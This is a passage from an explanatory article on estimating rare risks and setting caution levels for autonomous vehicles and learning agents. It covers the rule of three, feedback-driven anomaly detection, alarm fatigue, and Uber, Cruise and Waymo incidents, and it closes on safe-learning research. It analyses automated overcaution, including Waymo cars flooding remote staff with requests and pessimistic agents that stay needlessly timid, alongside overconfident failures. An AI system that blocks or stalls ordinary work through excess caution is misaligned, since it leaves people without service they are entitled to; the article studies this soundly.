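The decision rule for choosing a response uses the average chance of harm, and the upper bound is deliberately higher than that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that choosing 95% bounds to be conservative can backfire when someone uses them in a later decision. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism.

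Laplace's older formula estimates the chance of harm after *n* harmless encounters as 1/(*n* + 2). The estimate falls below 1 in 8,000 after about 8,000 encounters instead of 24,000. But the formula assumes that every rate of harm from 0% to 100% was equally likely before the first encounter, which is unrealistic for plastic bags.

Engineers usually know something about the risk beforehand, and that knowledge can matter more than the number of harmless encounters. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that a new kind of object is completely harmless and a 10% chance that it causes harm once in 100 encounters. The chance of harm in the first encounter is then 1 in 1,000. After 300 harmless encounters, the chance of harm in the next one falls to about 1 in 18,000, and the car can stop slowing down for the object. This works only because the engineers ruled out harm rates between zero and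 1 in 100. If the object might instead cause harm once in 5,000 encounters, 300 harmless encounters provide little information, because an object with that harm rate would cause no harm in 300 encounters 94% of the time.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, takes a similar view of the RAND calculation. The contributor argues that nobody would develop a car without many precautions, so the useful question is how much test mileage adds to the confidence engineers already had. That seems right, but the earlier confidence needs its own evidence, and there may be very little of it for an object nobody anticipated.

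### When 24,000 encounters count for much less

The rule of three assumes that the encounters are independent and all of the same kind, that conditions stay the same, and that the car carried on as it would have without an alarm. The table uses invented numbers to show how far the bound moves when one of these assumptions fails.

| 24,000 harmless encounters | Highest plausible rate of harm |
|---|---|
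| All the assumptions hold | 1 in 8,000 |
| They come from 240 places, with 100 passes at each | about 1 in 730 |
| New driving software replaced the old after the first 20,000 | about 1 in 1,300 |
| 23,900 were plastic bags and 100 were mattresses | about 1 in 33 for mattresses |
| The car slowed every time, which prevents 80% of the harm | 1 in 1,600 |

Encounters at the same place share causes. If a fleet passes the same inflatable figure outside a shop 100 times, it learns much less than it would from 100 different figures. With *m* passes at each place and a correlation of *r* between them, a standard correction is

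effective number of encounters = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

The second row uses a correlation of 0.1, which reduces 24,000 encounters to about 2,200.

The third row excludes all encounters from before the software update. That is stricter than necessary if the update changed only the map display, but engineers need a reason to keep counting the old encounters. The mailing-list contributor accepts that the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong. The calculation is still useful as a best case, because a claim that fails even under that assumption is too optimistic.

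If the software groups bags and mattresses together as "debris", thousands of harmless bags will lower its estimate of how dangerous mattresses are. Another message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* makes a related complaint that safety statistics can compare low-risk driving with an average that includes high-risk driving, and can hide hot spots of risk. Splitting the groups too finely causes the opposite problem, because a category such as "blue mattress, raining, left lane" may never have more than one member.

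The last row is the hardest to correct. If the car slowed for every object, its record shows only the rate of harm with slowing, which is a fifth of the rate without it. The fleet would need 120,000 harmless encounters to justify carrying on at full speed. If the car had stopped and asked a human every time, preventing 98% of the harm, the fleet would need 1.2 million. The more harm a precaution prevents, the less a clean record shows about the danger without it. Engineers can simulate what would have happened without the precaution, as they do when labelling takeovers, or relax it in small steps and collect new evidence at each one.

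### Reordering alarms with feedback

Engineers can also use harmless encounters to change the order in which people see alarms. They need far fewer examples to move an alarm down the list than to ignore it, because people can still see it there if the move was a mistake.

Das, Wong and colleagues, in *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery* (2016), developed a method for analysts who can check only a few dozen cases. Their detector combines many simple novelty scores, each based on a random mixture of the data's features:

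1. The detector gives every score the same weight and ranks the cases.
2. An analyst examines the top case and labels it as relevant or not.
3. The software adjusts the weights so that relevant cases score above the cut-off for the top 3% and irrelevant ones score below it. It penalises a relevant case that falls too low much more heavily, and it keeps the weights close to their original values.
4. The detector ranks the remaining cases again, and the analyst examines the new top one.

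On every dataset tested, analysts found more relevant cases with this feedback than without it. The method also works when every label so far is "not relevant", because it treats the case at the 3% cut-off as a temporary relevant example. This is useful when harm is rare, since an ordinary classifier can't learn from examples of only one class.

In 2018, Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, in *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization*, made the updates much simpler. They started from Isolation Forest, a detector that splits the data at random values until each case is alone. Unusual cases tend to end up alone after only a few splits. The splits form a tree, and the detector builds 100 such trees. In the simpler of their two versions:

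1. Every branch starts with a weight of 1. The detector adds up the weights along the path to each case, and the lowest average total is the most suspicious.
2. The analyst checks the most suspicious case.
3. If it is harmless, the software adds 1 to every branch on its path. If it is relevant, the software subtracts 1, but no weight goes below zero.
4. The detector ranks the cases again.

A computer's password file, for example, has an unusual pattern of access, but a security analyst knows why and isn't interested. Suppose that in one tree the password file's path has four branches, a similar file's path has five, and the two paths share three. When the analyst dismisses the password file, each shared branch counts for one more, so the similar file's total rises from 5 to 8 and it also moves down the list.

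Siddiqui and colleagues tested this on records from three computers that testers had attacked in an exercise for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The last two columns give the average number of checks needed to find the first item that was part of the attack.

| Computer | Items recorded | Items in the attack | Checks without feedback | Checks with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 137,000 | 42 | 42.7 | 2.7 |
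| 2 | 372,000 | 51 | 61.8 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 78,000 | 51 | 41.4 | 21.0 |

These are large savings, although the "analyst" was a program that always gave the correct label. Many items in the attacks behaved normally, so the detector missed them even with feedback.

Feedback can also narrow the search too much. In *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (2017), Das and colleagues note that a high value for one of the detector's settings makes it concentrate on areas where it has already found something and explore less. A later paper, *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* (2019), therefore offers a way to show the analyst a varied batch of cases.

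One harmless label can change these rankings a great deal, though by the rule of three it is almost no evidence about a danger that occurs once in 8,000 encounters. Such a large change is reasonable when an analyst is using the rankings to decide what to check next, but it would be reckless for a car to stop slowing for mattresses after one had turned out to be harmless.

### What astronomers have learned

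Astronomers have the same problem on a larger scale, because the strangest objects in a telescope's data are often faults in the data. Lochner and Bassett (2020), in *Astronomaly*, let a user rate objects from 0 to 5 by how interesting they are. A model predicts ratings for the other objects, and the program combines these with the novelty score:

new score = novelty score × tanh(*δ* − 1 + arctanh(*u*))

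Here *u* is the rating, rescaled to run from 0.1 to 0.95, and *δ* grows with the distance to the nearest object that the user has rated. Tanh levels off at 1, so ratings have less effect on objects unlike any the user has rated. An object that the user rated 0 keeps 10% of its novelty score. An unrated object with a predicted rating of 0 keeps about 63% if it is half the average distance from a rated object, and about 95% if it is at the average distance.

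It would be sensible for a safety system, too, to let experience with plastic bags lower its alarm for very similar objects and leave it almost unchanged for everything else. How well this works depends on which features the system uses to judge similarity. Lochner and Bassett point out that their features for galaxy shapes don't include colour, so the program couldn't pick out a rare type of galaxy known for being green.

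In their tests, feedback roughly doubled the number of interesting objects among the first 100 that the user saw. Sreejith and Nichol (2026) reported less favourable results in *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks*, which tested Astronomaly against two later methods, Protege and PineForest, on galaxy images and 430,431 records of how objects' brightness changed. Protege, an extension of Astronomaly, favours objects whose predicted rating is high or uncertain. PineForest replaces the trees that are worst at separating relevant cases from irrelevant ones.

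| Method | Variable stars in the first 100 objects | In the next 100 | Merging or disturbed galaxies in the first 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protege | 83 | 86 | 19 |
| PineForest | 78 | 56 | 70 |
| Astronomaly | 38 | 3 | 29 |

Of Astronomaly's second hundred objects, 97 were faults in the data, even though the user had already labelled 54 such faults. Protege did best on stars and worst on galaxies. Engineers therefore can't assume a feedback method is learning what they intend, even when it has worked well elsewhere, so they have to check what it ranks highly after training.

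These tools are already in regular use. *Anomaly detection in Fink. I. Discovery, follow-up, and classification of unusual sources* (2026) describes a project that collects experts' verdicts on telescope alerts through a public Telegram bot and periodically retrains its detector. In industrial inspection, *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) lets quality engineers edit the detector's stored examples of "normal" without retraining it. Engineers can fix a false alarm quickly this way, but presumably they can also quickly teach the detector that a real defect is normal.

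Astronomers can experiment safely because missing a star harms nobody. Their labels also record what a person finds interesting, which the person can judge on sight. It is much harder to judge whether a scene on the road would have ended in harm.

### How people and organisations relax too far

People adjust to harmless alarms without any formula. Doctors and nurses use the term *alarm fatigue* for when hospital staff get so many false or unimportant alarms that they stop reacting to them.

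Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. Of 168 genuine alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. A patient's movements, such as brushing their teeth, can set off even the most serious alarms.

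Drew and colleagues also describe a widely reported death in 2010. A patient's monitor sounded several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

The effect of the number of alarms on fatigue is less certain than such cases suggest. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that good evidence on the size of the effect is lacking and that researchers disagree on how to measure it. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses in Germany, those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly different fatigue from those who worked fewer. The survey was small, and both groups may have heard enough alarms to become fatigued.

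Organisations can also become less cautious even when they examine every warning carefully. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance* in a 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and the design did not allow for any such damage. Each time, the seals held well enough for the shuttle to return. Engineers and managers studied the damage, found reasons to consider it an acceptable risk, and then treated that much damage as normal. In January 1986, a seal failed after an unusually cold night, and all seven crew members died.

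Vaughan argued that the people involved had mostly followed their organisation's rules, and that the standard itself had moved in small steps. The shuttle had flown 24 times without being lost, but by the rule of three, that record excludes only loss rates above about 12%. The cold also made the earlier flights a poor guide to this one.

Warnings before an accident can seem more obvious in hindsight than they were, because most accepted deviations never lead to an accident and investigators seldom count them. Still, a driving system that retrained on every uneventful trip could also come to accept deviations without anyone deciding that it should. If it passed a cyclist with 40 centimetres to spare and nothing happened, the next version might learn that 40 centimetres is normal.

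### Ways to relax more safely

One safeguard is to have people check a random sample of the alarms the system dismisses. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, built this into a system that sends unfamiliar inputs to a human. At first, the human labels everything. The system starts accepting inputs by itself only when the estimated share of unfamiliar inputs it would wrongly accept, plus a margin for error, is below a limit such as 5%. It still sends a random share of the accepted inputs to the human to catch mistakes. If it sends 1% of them, each mistake found counts as 100. The guarantee holds only while the system keeps seeing the same kind of unfamiliar inputs. After a change, the system can exceed the limit until it adapts.

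The same design could work for harm, but a small audit can easily miss something rare. Suppose a fleet dismisses 1,000,000 alarms and staff check a random 10,000. If they find two dangerous cases, the best estimate is 200 in the million. If they find none, there could still be up to 300. If there were 10, the audit would have about a 90% chance of missing them all. It therefore makes sense to check a larger share of the categories where a mistake would be worst, such as 1% of the plastic bags and half of the large solid objects, and to weight the results accordingly.

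Frequent false alarms also aren't enough reason to relax the response to a severe category. The San Francisco hospital kept its alarms for a stopped heart and for ventricular fibrillation at the highest level, however often they were false, but reduced the alarm for very short runs of abnormal beats from that level to a single beep. To reduce false alarms in the severe categories, Drew and colleagues recommend better measurement, such as having the monitor compare all the available heart signals before it sounds. For a car, the equivalent would be a sensor that can tell a bag from a concrete block, or a physical test showing that the car can drive over an object safely. Either would be a better reason to ignore the object than a long series of encounters that ended well by luck.

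Engineers can often soften the car's response before they make its alarm less sensitive, for example by having the car slow where it used to stop. They should also record how close each encounter came to harm, because a mattress the car missed by ten centimetres and one two lanes away both count as "harmless" in a simple tally. For each relaxed threshold, they should list the conditions it was based on, so that if the software, sensors or city change, the car returns to its earlier caution until engineers have checked that the old encounters still apply.

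## When caution or confidence went wrong on the road

Self-driving car companies have made their cars both too confident and too cautious. Before a fatal crash in 2018, Uber had programmed its test cars to delay emergency braking because it worried about false alarms. During a power cut in 2025, Waymo's cars asked for human help so often that they added to the traffic jams. Two other cases are harder to classify. In 2023, a Cruise car caused harm with a manoeuvre meant to be cautious, and in 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes, in some cases possibly to avoid another hazard.

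### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a woman pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. An Uber test car was approaching at about 45 mph, driving itself with an operator in the driver's seat. Pedestrians and bicycles are both common, but according to the *Vehicle Automation Report* by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, Uber's design didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

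The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then kept changing its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
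| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It also treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. For about four seconds, every classification implied that there was no danger.

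The changes were themselves a reason for caution, because the software could not reliably identify the object ahead or predict its path. The car also had plenty of room to stop, since it was about 110 metres away when the radar first detected her, and hard braking would have stopped it in about 30 metres.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. The software then began what Uber called "action suppression", holding back the braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began, according to the NTSB's *Collision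 Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

After the delay, a second rule let the car brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently. By then it was too late, so the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

The recorded speeds give a rough estimate of how much these rules raised the impact speed. The car was about 22 metres from her 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had immediately braked as hard as its limits allowed, it would have hit her at about 30 mph. After the crash, Uber let the braking build up more quickly. With that change, the car would have hit her at just over 20 mph. A pedestrian is much more likely to survive being hit at 20 mph than at 39 mph, the actual impact speed.

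The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors. Uber relied on the operator as the main protection in an emergency, and its software switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever the software was driving.

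Uber's earlier crashes would have given little warning of this one. In the previous 18 months, its cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle ran into the back of the Uber car in 25 of them, and the Uber car hit something in only two. From that record, someone could easily have concluded that sudden braking was the greater danger, although the investigators don't report that Uber reasoned this way.

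Both the danger estimate and the response failed in Tempe, and Uber later changed both. The revised software kept an object's history when its classification changed, and it braked hard without the delay, even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber ran a later version on the recorded sensor data and reported that it would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber also told the NTSB that removing the delay hadn't increased false alarms. That is encouraging, but Uber was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms there would have been at 45 mph.

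### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman at a junction in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise explained the error in a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Cruise's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to move the car out of traffic after a side impact.

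Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. It was dangerous here because the software had one fact wrong. Suppose that blocking the lane has a loss of 1 and driving on with a person underneath has a loss of 10,000. By the expected-loss rule, the car should pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. That chance might be low enough after another vehicle scrapes the car on an empty road, but not when the car has just hit a pedestrian.

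Cruise estimated that, without a software change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need 30 million to 300 million miles without such a crash to rule out rates that low. Engineers therefore couldn't expect to learn about this danger from ordinary driving and would have had to ask in advance what could make each fallback harmful.

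California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so they would remain stopped after a similar collision. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA had left out the dragging. Anyone who used that report as a training example would have labelled the car's response harmless.

### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout, 2025

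On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars already had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car also sent a request for a human to confirm that its choice was safe.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the power cut caused a sudden rise in the cars' requests for confirmation, and the human staff fell behind. Cars waiting for an answer held up already congested streets. City officials were asking residents to stay off the roads so emergency crews could get through. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to park, and brought them back to its depots in stages.

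Each request may have been reasonable on its own, but one power cut caused all of them at once. In an invented example, the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally get 10. If a power cut raises this to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front.

A request for help therefore causes more disruption when many other cars are also sending requests. A car with a fixed threshold for asking will keep sending requests even when an answer would take 15 minutes, and it may block an ambulance while it waits. It would be better to raise the threshold as the queue grows, or to have the car wait somewhere out of the way. The cars may have estimated the danger adequately in this case, but the choice of response failed because the fallback relied on people who couldn't keep up with the requests.

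Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It then began an update that gives the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". A district-wide outage is a likely explanation for a dark signal, so cars with this information can make fewer requests without simply accepting more risk. Waymo doesn't say in its account how much of the change comes from better information and how much from a higher threshold for requesting confirmation.

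The 7,000 crossings are weaker evidence for the update than they may seem. Even if none of them led to a crash, the crash rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,300, by the rule of three. A human had also confirmed some of the crossings, and those are little evidence of what the cars would have done without help.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes, 2026

The next year, Waymo's cars had the opposite problem and drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. A closed lane is not very strange, but the signs, cones and work vehicles differ from one closure to the next.

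Waymo described the first cases in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the later counts, which come from the November recall documents.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six entries into construction zones in Phoenix |
| May 18 | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
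| June 16 to 29 | Waymo updates the software on all its driverless cars |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more incidents |
| November 6 | Waymo updates the software again |
| November 9 | Three more incidents |

In Phoenix, Waymo's cars didn't recognise the signs that closed the ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving there while it worked on a fix, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). A month later, its cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closure.

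The recall report gives two possible causes for the May incidents, joined by "and/or", so both may have played a part. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". In the second case, the car would have wrongly ranked some other hazard, which the report doesn't name, as worse than driving at speed through a place where people might be working.

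The June update addressed both. It made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones higher priority, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made more remote help available to cars that entered a zone. The company began returning to freeways on June 25, but by autumn its cars were entering closed lanes again.

The November 6 update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three Waymo cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) identifies the police vehicle as a Highway Patrol car.

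Even three days without an incident would have been weak evidence that the update worked. There had been eight incidents in the previous 37 days, and at that rate there was about a 50% chance of going three days without one even if the update changed nothing. Waymo would have needed about 14 days without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen, and longer if incidents tend to cluster, as they did in May.

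The California DMV then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*) and cited their repeated entries into active construction zones. The restriction stays in place until Waymo corrects the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in the rest of the country.

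On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls. The one for closed lanes covers 4,488 cars, compared with 3,871 in the earlier recall. Press figures for the fleet vary partly because the earlier recall included only fifth-generation cars that could drive on freeways without a driver, while the later one also covers the sixth generation. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

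The other recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The Waymo car had obeyed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem on November 6.

Claims Journal also reports a federal inquiry into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. Waymo released an update to fix this in late 2025, but most of the violations happened after the company said the fix was in place. In both the school-bus and the closed-lane cases, Waymo fixed the examples it had, and the cars then failed on new ones. The weak steps were recognizing or ranking the danger and checking that an update had worked.

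### Did the blackout update cause the closed-lane incidents?

Waymo made its cars bolder after the blackout, and they later drove into construction zones, but no published evidence shows that the first led to the second. The NHTSA recall report doesn't mention the blackout update, and the causes it lists concern freeway hazards, not dark traffic signals.

After the blackout, Waymo wanted fewer delays from requests for human confirmation, but in June it made its cars slower and gave them more access to human help in construction zones. A company can sensibly do both, because waiting at a dark junction and driving past a road crew have very different consequences.

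To test whether the blackout update led cars into the closed lanes, Waymo could replay their approaches with the earlier software. If that software also drove between the cones, the update wasn't the cause.

### How the incidents compare with crash rates

Waymo says that, by its own figures, its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a September 2026 claim that Rivers repeats. In its account of the December 2025 blackout, Waymo said its cars had driven more than 100 million driverless miles. By the RAND calculation, that was too few miles to show that its cars cause no more deaths than human drivers.

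None of the failures in 2025 and 2026 contradicts the 95% figure. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn closed-lane incidents, so they don't add to its crash rate. Neither do cars that block a street during a power cut, unless someone hits them.

An average can also hide a serious weakness in a rare setting. Suppose Waymo's cars have 5% of the human rate of serious crashes on ordinary roads but 100 times the human rate in closed lanes, and that one mile in 100,000 is in a closed lane. Their overall rate would be 5.1% of the human rate, and Waymo could still truthfully claim about 95% fewer serious crashes.

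The collision-free record in closed lanes is also very short. Even if all eleven incidents were independent, they rule out only collision rates above about 24% per incident. The three on November 9 may well have shared a cause, which would weaken the evidence further.

Under California's ban, some passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will ride with a human driver instead. If the 95% figure also held on freeways, the ban could lead to more serious crashes than it prevents. But the figure is an average over all of Waymo's driving and doesn't measure how the cars perform around road crews. Waymo's cars had kept entering closed lanes even after the company tried narrower measures, including better identification of planned closures. Because people work on foot in those lanes and there is no tested fix, the ban seems justified until Waymo has better evidence that its cars will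 stay out.

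## Acting cautiously with no record of past harm

Most of the methods so far learn from past events, such as a crash, a takeover or a failed run. Some systems can't wait for such a record, because their first serious mistake may be irreversible. A surgical robot can't try every possible cut to find out which ones kill the patient. Yet most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees essentially try everything and rely on later gains to make up for early losses.

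*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses a puzzle called the "Heaven or Hell" problem to show why an agent can't avoid a permanent mistake by reasoning alone. The agent has two possible actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. (*Reward* is the number that designers program an agent to maximise.) Nothing in the agent's experience indicates which action is which, so it can only guess.

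The same argument applies to an unfamiliar object on the road. Suppose the object is harmless in one world and deadly in another, and the agent's experience so far is identical in both. The agent will act the same way in both worlds, so it will be either needlessly cautious in the first or reckless in the second. To do better, it needs information beyond that experience.

### Treating the stated goal as evidence

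One source is the designer's instructions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test maps contain only dirt, grass and the target, so she never thinks about lava. A robot that takes her reward literally has no reason to avoid lava and may drive through it.

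*Inverse reward design* treats the stated reward as evidence about what Alice wants, not as a definition of it. The robot assumes that she chose a reward that works well on the maps she had in mind. In the simplest version, the true reward is a sum of features, such as the number of grass squares on a path, each multiplied by a weight. Then

chance that Alice states this reward is proportional to exp(*β* × true reward that it earns on the training map)

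where *β* reflects how good a designer she is. The training map has no lava, so the weight on lava has no effect on this formula. Alice's stated reward therefore reveals something about her view of grass and nothing about her view of lava.

The robot then draws a sample of the rewards she might have meant and plans for the worst of them. In this invented example, each step subtracts 1 from the reward. The short path takes six steps, two of them on lava, and the detour takes ten.

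| True value of each lava square | Short path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −26 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +10 | 14 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |
| Worst case | **−26** | **−10** |

If the robot maximised the average, it would cross the lava. Because it plans for the worst case, it takes the detour.

If the two squares held gold instead, every number in the table would be the same, because Alice's training map had no gold either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot "also avoids potentially good things, like a giant pot of gold". *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the policy as keeping the variance of the possible rewards low. A possible windfall raises that variance just as a possible disaster does.

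The method is still more selective than a novelty score. A new arrangement of dirt and grass doesn't make the robot cautious, because Alice's reward covers both. But the robot can become cautious when familiar sensor readings appear in a new combination. In one test, two sensors had always agreed about the terrain during training, but for lava, one sensor's reading matched grass and the other's matched the target. The robot went to the real target, where both readings matched the target.

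Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on maps that were 5% lava. When each type of terrain had its own feature, the robot reliably avoided the lava. It did worse when software first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. That software had no class for lava, so there was a good chance it would label at least one lava square as the target. A car whose vision software classifies a mattress as bare road would have the same problem.

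The method assumes that the designer's reward works well in the training environment, an assumption that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps. The robot's list of possible rewards must also include something close to the true one. Someone also has to choose a baseline that counts as zero reward, because the worst case depends on it. If staying at the starting point counts as zero under every possible reward, a very uncertain robot will tend to stay there, which is reasonable on a lawn but could be dangerous on a motorway.

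### Planning for the worst plausible world

The robot in the lava example knows how the world works but not what its designer wants. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, consider an agent that is uncertain about the world itself. It has a large set of *world-models*, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will get after any action. The agent updates the probability of each model as it gains experience. At each step:

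1. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level, *β*.
2. It works out the expected reward of each policy under each of those models and keeps the lowest figure.
3. It picks the policy whose lowest figure is highest.
4. It hands the choice to a mentor if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero. The mentor can be a person or a program known to be safe.

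Suppose a car comes to an unfamiliar object, and rewards run from 0 to 1. The numbers are invented.

| World-model | Probability | Drive over it | Go round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object is harmless | 90% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| It damages the car | 8% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| It causes a fatal crash | 2% | 0 | 0.7 |

With *β* at 0.85, the agent considers only the first model and drives over the object. It adds the second model at 0.95 and the third at 0.99, and in both cases it drives round the object. Driving over the object has an average reward of about 0.86, so the expected-loss rule would favour it. Once the pessimistic agent includes a model, it ignores how improbable that model is.

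Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, this agent does at least as well as the mentor and the chance that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause an event that has never happened before. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, but a program must be able to recognise it within set limits on time and memory.

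The proof of the third result uses an imaginary trap. For any event, there is a world-model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no observation can count against this trap model without counting equally against the true one. If *β* is high enough, the agent always includes the trap model, so any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or defers to the mentor. The chance that it keeps to this for its whole lifetime is at least

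1 − (1 − *β*) / (*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the initial probability of the true world-model and *c* is the trap model's initial probability divided by *w*.

This can require extreme pessimism. If *w* is 1% and the trap model is a thousandth as probable, *β* must be 0.9999999 to guarantee a 99% chance. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model becomes more probable before the agent takes over. If *w* rose to nearly 1, a *β* of 0.99999 would be enough.

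The same proof applies to harmless events, so the agent may stay timid. There is a trap model for taking a new street or driving over a plastic bag for the first time, and experience can't rule that model out until someone tries the action. A very pessimistic agent therefore leaves many harmless actions that haven't been tried before to the mentor, whom it consults less and less.

The agent can still improve on what the mentor has shown it. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, but heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent would use any pattern it was more than 99% sure of, and that people often miss such patterns.

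No computer could run the agent in full, because updating so many world-models would take too much computation. The guarantees about performance and deferring also have no deadline, so they don't show how long the agent would take to match the mentor. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) presents a related agent that assigns negative value to novelty, and proves how quickly its performance converges. This agent's mentors need to know only one safe action in each situation, not every catastrophic action.

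### Learning which action is safe

Cohen and Hutter's agent depends on a mentor to avoid being too timid. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an agent could learn for itself when to be cautious and which action is cautious.

The researchers trained 2,000 neural networks to predict reward from the same familiar data, each from a different random starting point. The networks mostly agree on familiar inputs but can disagree on unfamiliar ones. To build a policy, the researchers repeatedly drew *N* networks, found the *k* that predicted the lowest reward for the current policy, and adjusted the policy to increase the reward those *k* predicted. Setting *k* = 1 and *N* = 20 roughly optimizes the policy for the worst case, while setting *k* = *N* optimizes it for the average.

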